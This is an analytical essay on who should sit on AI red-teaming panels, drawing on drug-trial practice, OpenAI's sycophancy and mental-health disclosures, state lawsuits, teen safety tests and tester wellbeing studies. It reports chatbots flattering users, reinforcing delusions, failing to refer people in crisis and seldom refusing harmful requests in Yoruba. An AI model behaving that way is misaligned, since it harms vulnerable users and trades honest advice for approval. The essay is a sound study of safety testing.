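OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before release. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour mostly gave good results. Safety tests focused on malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Staff chatted with the model at length, and a few ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honest advice.

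Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some staff testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though none named sycophancy. OpenAI released it based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test probably had the most representative panel, since its members were real users, yet they approved the faulty version. Balancing the panel by sex or ethnicity would have done little to help, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like agreement. A simple test might have caught the problem: submit the same bad business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. But OpenAI would also have had to make passing a sycophancy test a condition of release. It already had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

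Average approval can also hide harm to a few people. An estimate that OpenAI published later suggests that if 100,000 users had tried the update for a week, about 70 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if all 70 had rejected the update, approval would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and some of them might well have preferred a chatbot that agreed with their delusions.

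### One user in 1,400

That estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October. It covers three kinds of conversation and reports how two versions of GPT-5 handled test conversations that the company had chosen for their difficulty. A program scored the answers against OpenAI's own guidelines:

| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Acceptable answers, August 2025 version | Acceptable answers, October 2025 version |
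|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites the first of these shares alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed. Together, the two figures imply that about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same calculation gives 1.2 million with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

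These numbers are uncertain because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 are in crisis, and a program detects all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 17 people, 10 of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and that small changes in method can greatly change the estimates. The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. They are more like a count of patients who take a drug and have a risk factor than a count of patients who react badly to it.

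Still, they show why an ordinary panel is unlikely to include anyone in this state. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the chance that a random panel of 100 includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.0007)^100 ≈ 7%.

A panel as large as Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers would have about a 20% chance of including at least one person who shows such signs. A 95% chance would require nearly 4,300 people. Balancing the panel by sex and ethnicity hardly changes this. Even if men were twice as likely as women to show such signs, replacing an all-female panel of 100 with an evenly mixed one would raise the chance only from about 5% to 7%.

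The attribute that matters here is clinical, so a company would have to recruit for it directly. It could not reasonably ask people in the middle of a psychotic episode to provoke a chatbot into endorsing their delusions, but people who have recovered from one could describe what they would have typed, and clinicians who treat such patients know many of the patterns. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, who wrote model answers, analysed the chatbot's replies or rated them. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which is modest because guessing between two options would produce agreement about half the time.

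Before October 2025, OpenAI's standard tests for new models covered suicide and self-harm, but not emotional reliance or other mental-health emergencies. Of these three subjects, the August version of GPT-5 did best on suicide and self-harm. This may be a coincidence, because the three sets of test conversations may differ in difficulty, but it is what one would expect if developers fix the problems they test for.

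The October scores probably make the new version look better than it is, since OpenAI used the same kind of guidelines to train and grade it. Clinicians who compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. But their baseline was a different model, so the two results are not directly comparable.

A domain expert therefore had the best chance of catching this failure early. Once a clinician has described how a delusion develops, a program can easily write thousands of variations. Some would need to be long conversations, because a model that responds well to one alarming message may behave differently after hundreds of friendly ones.

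### What the lawsuits allege

Much of the public evidence of harm has come from users and bereaved families. A 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman claims in a lawsuit that prolonged use of ChatGPT caused delusions and severe psychiatric problems, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot when it filed a case against the company behind Character.AI. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had asked more than a dozen technology companies for better safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

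Florida sued OpenAI in June. The complaint cites the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, which followed extensive conversations with ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and seemingly compassionate to win users' trust, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents,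 authorities or friends.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states coordinated the eight complaints, share counsel and use large identical passages. The complaints are therefore not eight independent discoveries. Analysts of drug reports remove duplicates for the same reason.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It added that no system could be perfect and that it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

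The states rely on consumer protection laws, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A verdict against the company would not necessarily establish that ChatGPT caused a particular death, or how often it harms people. According to the same article, OpenAI will probably argue that the people harmed were in crisis long before they opened the app.

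That may be true of many of them, but ChatGPT could still have made things worse, just as a drug can harm someone who was already ill. Investigators face the same difficulty as with any adverse event, which the drug may or may not have caused. Their advantage over doctors is that a saved conversation records exactly what the chatbot wrote and when. Clinicians can read it and judge whether the replies were dangerous, even if nobody can tell what would have happened without them.

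OpenAI has acknowledged that the April 2025 update was sycophantic, that none of its release tests measured sycophancy, and that an earlier GPT-5 often fell short in difficult mental-health conversations. The central allegations, that ChatGPT caused serious harm and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, remain unproved. The company has denied wrongdoing in similar cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*.

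### Teenagers and the August 2026 version

Chatbots' failures with teenagers are a better argument for broad panels, because age is a demographic trait. Many chatbot users are teenagers, but red teams include few of them. None of the 115 Anthropic crowdworkers who answered the company's survey was under 25. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites a survey in which 40% of Americans aged 9 to 17 mentioned ChatGPT when asked about the chatbots they had used.

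On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for accounts that belong or seem to belong to users aged 13 to 17. The institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT shortly beforehand and then ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all.

ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, it failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the mental-health conversations that the institute thought warranted a referral. Some protections had weakened. The institute concluded that OpenAI should keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer them a safe version.

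Reusing a fixed list of prompts was enough to find the missed referrals, so the testers' ages probably mattered little. Testers also explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent received no alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. A test that starts a new account for every prompt could not have revealed this difference.

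Tests run by teenagers might have shown more clearly whether ChatGPT's age detection works. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. But OpenAI's program also estimates age from activity times, usage patterns and topics. If adults operated these accounts during office hours, those signals may have correctly indicated an adult user. Measuring how often the program mistakes teenagers for adults requires accounts that teenagers use.

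### A failure that follows language

After GPT-4o mini was released, Anyanwu and colleagues found that it rarely refused harmful requests in Yoruba. One Yoruba speaker of any background, without medical or legal expertise, could have noticed this before release. The cheapest way to look for it would have been to translate an existing list of harmful requests.

### How a failure reaches the developer

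Users can flag bad answers, often with a thumbs-down button, but this works best for failures that annoy them. A patient with a rash knows that something is wrong, whereas a person whose delusion a chatbot has just confirmed may press thumbs-up. Collecting more ratings would not remove this bias, and could make the problem worse if they are used in training. OpenAI used such ratings to train its April 2025 update and later concluded that they can favour agreeable answers.

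OpenAI responded partly by considering an opt-in trial before some future releases. Volunteers could give more detailed opinions than a feedback button allows, but people in a mental-health crisis seem unlikely to sign up.

Researchers outside the company can disclose a flaw privately and publish it after the developer has had time to respond, a practice that comes from computer security. It suits people with technical skills who report flaws they can reproduce on demand, such as a prompt that defeats a safety filter. It is poorly suited to reporting a dependence that a user developed over three months of conversation with a model, and the relatives who notice the dependence may have no access to the account.

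Public incident databases collect cases of harm largely from news coverage, so they tend to contain dramatic events involving well-known companies. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal records, but they usually require an identifiable victim and a lawyer. Slightly worse answers for thousands of Yoruba speakers may never appear in a database or a lawsuit. Reports of drug side effects are also skewed, towards richer places with more doctors, but nobody seems to have measured who reports chatbot failures.

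Developers can also search their own traffic, as OpenAI did for its estimates, and count both the bad answers and all the others. Drug regulators' databases of reactions contain reports of harm but no count of the patients who took the drug safely. Outsiders studying chatbots usually have to rely on samples. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* mentions a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio suggests a problem but doesn't establish one, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions.

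Searching conversations reduces users' privacy. Two ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. People who fear that a stranger will read their messages may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, which would make those users harder to find.

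### Finding a group that nobody has labelled

Developers often do not know a user's ethnicity, illness or first language. Even among AI medical devices approved in the United States, fewer than 4% come with information on race or ethnicity, according to a review cited in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests a way to find badly served groups without such information.

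The researchers first trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. A sorting program then divided 22,281 test images into 15 groups, using the model's predictions and visual features from a separate, general-purpose model. The program had no information about the patients. The researchers compared the first model's accuracy across the groups, and only afterwards looked up what the patients or images in each group had in common.

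Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by labels such as sex, age, race and other illnesses. Without the 61% group, the range is 76% to 92%, barely wider than the range for labelled groups. The 61% group consisted almost entirely of images that the model had marked as showing an enlarged heart, and about four in ten were false alarms. Because the sorting program used the model's predictions, it had probably grouped these images by the model's answer rather than by anything about the patients.

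The share of enlarged hearts that the model caught is stronger evidence for the method. The model caught 47% overall but only 10% in one discovered group, marked by high body weight and male sex. That group contained few enlarged hearts, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 20%, still far below the average. Checking sex and weight separately would not have revealed the problem, because the model caught 48% among men and 47% among the most obese patients.

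In another group, characterised by patients who needed an interpreter, the model detected 37%. An X-ray does not show what language a patient speaks, so language must have been a proxy for something else, perhaps the tubes and other medical devices that were also common in that group. Recruiting testers who spoke the patients' languages would not have exposed the problem, though a radiologist might have recognised it from the images.

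A chatbot company could sort conversations in the same way, by features such as topic, wording and length, and compare the rate of bad answers in each group. It would first need someone to decide which answers were bad, whereas Bissoto and colleagues had a diagnosis for every X-ray. It might also struggle to say who the affected users were. In the X-ray study, the descriptions of seven of the 15 groups include the word "unknown".

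### Corrections in days, and new versions

OpenAI finished releasing the April 2025 update on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By contrast, Britain took about two years to suspend benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug that caused fatal liver damage in elderly patients. Once regulators recognise a reaction, they can only withdraw the drug or change how doctors use it, because nobody can alter the tablets patients already have.

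A bad update also spreads much faster than a new medicine. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 0.07% of them showed signs of psychosis or mania, that was about 350,000 people that week.

Less obvious failures take longer to correct. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release checks. In October, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models.

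Each new version of a chatbot then raises the question again. A drug's molecule stays the same, so evidence about it accumulates for decades, but evidence about a chatbot can be out of date within months. All the incidents in the eight states' complaints may predate the August 2026 teen version, as Fortune notes, so even a thorough trial of those claims might reveal little about the product teenagers now use. The states reply that it is far from clear the current version is any less dangerous.

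A company can rerun its old tests on each new version of a model, often overnight, but its definitions of a failure also change. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones, so a lower failure rate could mean that the model is safer or that failures were counted differently.

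## Choosing the panel and what a broad one costs

A company that wants to catch more failures before release can pay only a limited number of testers. If it allocates places in proportion to each group's share of users, it may recruit almost nobody from the groups where most failures occur.

### Dividing 100 places

Bergman and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a program that detects hate speech in Portuguese and has to work wherever people speak the language. A random sample of Portuguese text from the web would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, and most of it would come from people wealthy enough to be online. The program could score well on this sample and still fail in Angola or Mozambique.

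They recommend choosing the groups first, then collecting enough text from each to cover the ways its members express hatred. Only three of the 32 papers they reviewed from a 2022 conference track on datasets explicitly considered groups. In their hypothetical example, Portugal has ten times as many unique hateful words and phrases as Brazil, so the test might need ten times as many examples from Portugal, although far fewer people live there.

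Their argument is about test data, but it can be extended to people. Suppose that 75% of a program's users are in Brazil, 12% in Angola, 8% in Mozambique and 5% in Portugal. The program mishandles 100 expressions peculiar to Portugal and 10 peculiar to each of the other countries, 130 in all. Only testers from a country can find its failures, and each tester has a 5% chance of finding any one of them. All these figures are invented. If the testers succeed or fail independently, n of them will find on average a share 1 − 0.95^n of their country's failures:

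| Rule | Brazil | Angola | Mozambique | Portugal | Failures found, of 130 | Share found for the average user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to users | 75 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 83% |
| Equal numbers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 94 | 72% |
| More where failures are likely | 14 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 110 | 53% |

No division of 100 places finds more failures than the one in the last row. It gives Portugal about four times as many places as Brazil, not ten times, because one tester can find many failures and later testers mostly repeat what earlier ones found.

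But this panel finds only about half of the failures that affect Brazilians, who are three quarters of the users. The last column gives the share of failures found in each country, averaged over all users. The proportional panel is the best of the three by that measure, but it finds only 23% of the failures in Portugal. A panel with equal numbers from each country is a reasonable compromise, since it finds 72% of the failures in every country. Failures also differ in severity, and Bergman and colleagues argue for extra testing where people are least able to absorb the harm, such as in politically unstable countries where hate speech is especially dangerous.

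A company also has to guess where the failures are. If the 100 failures were in Angola instead of Portugal, the panel in the last row would find only 71 of the 130, while equal numbers would still find 94. A pilot with ten testers from each country would reduce this risk. It would find about 40 failures in Portugal and four in each of the others, and the 60 remaining places would be enough to reach the best allocation.

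### Recruiting for what people know

Country is a useful category in this example because it predicts which slurs a person knows. Standard categories such as age, gender and race are often less useful. Bergman and colleagues point out that these mostly come from censuses or discrimination law, leave out many relevant groups and can fail to apply outside the United States, Canada and Europe. As in drug trials, a category may only be a proxy for the real cause.

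A company could instead start from a failure and ask what someone would need to know or have experienced to trigger or recognise it. They might need to know the dialect to spot a slur, have diabetes or treat it to spot bad advice about insulin, or drive a lorry to spot wrong answers about how long lorry drivers must rest. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly matches occupations to problems, with policy experts looking for conflicts with regulations and specialists judging what would happen in practice.

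OpenAI follows a version of this approach. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends beginning each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The company gave priority to fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, while experience with misinformation and biased pictures mattered more for DALL-E 3, an image generator.

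To find failures that nobody has imagined yet, a company also needs some testers with varied backgrounds and open-ended instructions. Ordinary demographic breadth is a sensible rule for choosing these testers, though no experiment has shown how many places on the panel to reserve for them.

### What NIST and OpenAI ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes some of the most explicit official advice on who should be on a panel. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* of July 2024 states that "Demographically and interdisciplinarily diverse AI red teams can be used to identify flaws". It also suggests seeking "active and direct feedback from affected communities" through red-teaming or other structured methods.

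NIST's guidance is voluntary. One suggested action is to consult people with expertise in the setting where the system will be used, "and/or who are representative of the populations associated with the context of use". Because of the "and/or", a company could follow this advice with a panel of only experts. NIST does not specify which groups to include or how many people from each.

NIST may drop even this advice. The profile accompanies the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which it is now revising. According to a notice on the framework's web page, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. The notice does not mention the profile, so it is unclear whether NIST will keep the sentence about diverse red teams.

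OpenAI's statements describe preferences and practices, not duties. When OpenAI (2023) invited applications to its Red Teaming Network, its criteria included "traditionally underrepresented groups", wide geographic representation and fluency in more than one language. A year later, Ahmad and colleagues wrote that the ideal panel "may vary across axes such as" profession, education, gender, age, location and language. Their examples do not include ethnicity or disability, and the paper sets no minimum for any group.

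### What to publish about a panel

Ahmad and colleagues include testers' backgrounds among the details a developer might disclose. But a list of backgrounds reveals little about who did the work, and in Anthropic's 2022 exercise a small minority of the crowdworkers did most of it. A more informative disclosure would give, for each group, the number of people, their hours, the prompts they wrote, the outputs they rated and the distinct failure modes they found. Readers would also need the instructions and the rule for combining ratings.

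NIST's own pilot shows how easily such details can be left out. NIST (2025) tested AI applications that discussed television programmes, planned meals and gave travel advice. Seven people annotated the 508 conversations, but only four of them judged whether a risk was present. The printed questionnaire for red-teamers covers their strategy, their effort and how many of their attacks succeeded, but not their background. NIST may have recorded this when it recruited them, but readers cannot tell from the questionnaire results whether people with different backgrounds found different problems.

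Privacy limits how much a company can publish. If a panel has only one deaf tester, a table of results by disability could identify her. The company could merge the smallest groups in the published figures and let approved researchers examine the full records, with the testers' consent.

### The bill for a broad panel

Recruiting people costs much more than running prompts but much less than a drug trial. Rastogi and colleagues paid universities an average of $120 to $150 per participant in a project where students in Ghana, Nigeria and India tested image generators. For 524 students, that comes to between $63,000 and $79,000, or $2.40 to $3.00 for each failure they submitted. The total is less than twice the median cost per patient in a pivotal drug trial. The full cost was higher, because the universities also paid supervisors, and Google's researchers met those supervisors every week.

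The students also had to look at disturbing images. They could all drop out at any time and received practical tips and a list of mental health resources. In Punjab, the project budgeted for a counsellor as well, and about 39% of the students there used this support.

This figure shows substantial demand for help, but not that red-teaming harmed 39% of the students. Some may have seen the counsellor out of curiosity or because of other worries, and there was no comparison group. The project did not budget for a counsellor at the other three universities, so nobody knows how many students there would have used one.

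### Asking people to provoke insults about themselves

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, a South Korean study of 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, measured the effect on testers more directly. Many South Koreans look down on these universities and call them *jibangdae*, a derogatory word for regional colleges. The stigma can affect people's jobs, friendships and marriages, but a company that recruited by sex, age and ethnicity would only by chance include people who had experienced it.

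After a 20-minute introduction, participants spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot insult people like them. They chose which chatbot to use, and most picked ChatGPT. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

Participants drew many of their prompts from their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in one neighbourhood hired only graduates of prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate for a tutoring job and then disparages the graduate to a friend on the phone.

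Participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The last column below is Cohen's d, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes:

| Measure | Change | Size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stigmatised | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (how people regard their own group and think others do) | Fell | 0.47 |
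| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of 1.08 would mean that distress rose in about 86% of people. The fall in collective self-esteem is much less certain. Its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold, and the fall would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six measures.

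The researchers describe individual self-esteem as stable, but a sample of 20 is too small to show that. Their test statistic implies a small fall (d of about 0.27), and the true fall could have been as large as the one in collective self-esteem.

Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some began to accept what the chatbot wrote. One said, "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Yet 14 participants thought the session was too short. In interviews, many described pride in their skill, a sense of protecting others and a more critical attitude to AI. The study had no before-and-after measure of this sense of agency, and people may have wanted to sound positive in interviews about a study they had chosen to join.

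The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of insults about one's own group from the effect of any offensive text, or of 45 minutes of demanding work. It also had no participants from prestigious universities. Outsiders might have found many of the same failures with less distress, although participants believed, plausibly, that outsiders could not ask such searching questions.

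As a safeguard, the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. That was clearly right, but the people an insult would hurt most may also know the most about it. A company could interview such people about their experiences, with suitable support, and have someone else run the attacks.

Automation could also reduce the exposure. One participant made eight attacks, five of which reused the same role-play with a different character, such as a job interviewer or a blind date. After she supplied the idea, a program could have tried hundreds of other characters, leaving her to judge only a sample of the answers. The researchers also suggest counting a chatbot's good answers as achievements, so that testers can succeed without being insulted.

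NIST's profile, which is also voluntary, recommends assessing the wellbeing of people exposed to offensive material while a generative AI system is trained and maintained.

### Breadth for legitimacy

People might be entitled to a say in how a company tests a product that affects them, even if a broad panel found no extra failures. Bergman and colleagues write that some groups "may have an intrinsic right to be included in the evaluation". An experiment comparing how many failures two panels find cannot refute this argument, but the argument is also no reason to expect a broad panel to find more.

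Finding failures and sharing influence fairly can require different panels. Giving 58 of 100 places to a country with 5% of the users is a good way to find failures if most of the failures occur there, but it would be hard to defend as a fair way to share influence. Legitimacy also depends on what panel members can do. Bergman and colleagues describe a "ladder of representation" that runs from exclusion, through tokenism, to real inclusion and control, and they call representation as test data "the bare-minimum".

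A panel that attacks a model for an afternoon and never hears what came of its work ranks low on this ladder, however varied its members are. It would rank higher if members could add to the list of failures and get a public answer when the company rejected their findings. Some communities may prefer not to take part, particularly if inclusion means a company collects more data about them.

### Breadth for trust

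People may also trust a product more if testers like them took part. The best evidence comes from medicine, where Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) found in *Representation and Extrapolation* that doctors who treat Black patients were more willing to prescribe drugs tested on representative samples.

Alsan and colleagues showed doctors descriptions of invented diabetes drugs, randomly varying each drug's effectiveness and the share of Black participants in its trial. Their 2022 working paper reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the Black share raised doctors' intention to prescribe by 0.11 standard deviations, about half the effect of an equivalent increase in effectiveness. The Black share had almost no effect on doctors who rarely saw Black patients.

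A second experiment involved 275 Black and White patients with high blood pressure. When Black patients saw a representative trial, they were 20 percentage points more likely to expect the drug to work as well for them as it had in the trial. The make-up of the trial had no significant effect on White patients.

Both experiments measured opinions about hypothetical prescriptions. Some doctors don't share these doubts. In *Physician Perspectives on Reducing Curative Cancer Treatment Intensity for Populations Underrepresented*, 24 of the doctors interviewed (61.5%) were comfortable applying trial results to patients the trials had poorly represented, and another 12 were comfortable in some cases. Many thought the biology of the tumour mattered more than the patient's age or race.

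Trust can rise without any new discovery about the drug. Alsan and colleagues cite a review of 290 drug approvals, about 80% of which did not report results for Black patients separately. Of those that did, 91.4% found no difference in benefits and 98.1% found none in side effects. The trials may have missed some real differences because they had so few Black participants. Still, these figures give little reason to think that each gain in trust comes from finding a drug reaction that a narrower trial would have missed.

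Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a chatbot and its testers. If the effect held there too, a company could win trust by advertising a diverse panel whose members wrote hardly any prompts. Publishing what each group did, as well as who was in it, would make this harder.

### Tokens and spokespeople

Critics of demographic panels worry about tokenism, in which a company recruits one member of a group mainly so that it can say it did. Bergman and colleagues compare this to giving extra weight to a few data points, which in effect only copies them. For example, counting one Mozambican tester's results 12 times adds nothing to what that tester knows about Mozambique.

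A panel member who is the only one from their group can still help find failures. Suppose 100 groups have 10 failures each, and every tester has a 5% chance of finding each failure in their own group. One tester from each group would find about 50 failures, while 25 testers from each of four groups would find only about 29. But with one tester per group, each tester would miss, on average, 95% of their own group's failures, so the company could not honestly claim to have checked that the product works for that group. A lone rater is in an even weaker position, because the other raters can outvote her.

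Another objection is that demographic recruiting turns individuals into spokespeople for their groups. A company may ask a Mozambican tester what Mozambicans find offensive, although she can speak reliably only for herself. The evidence on raters supports this objection, because raters' demographic groups explained little of the variation in how strict they were.

The objection applies more to opinions than to knowledge. A tester can explain what a slur means without claiming that everyone in her country would be equally upset by it. When judging harm, a company can ask several people from the group, record their reasons and keep their disagreements instead of reducing them to one "Mozambican view". It should also let panel members choose what to test, so that a Mozambican chemist, for example, can test chemistry.
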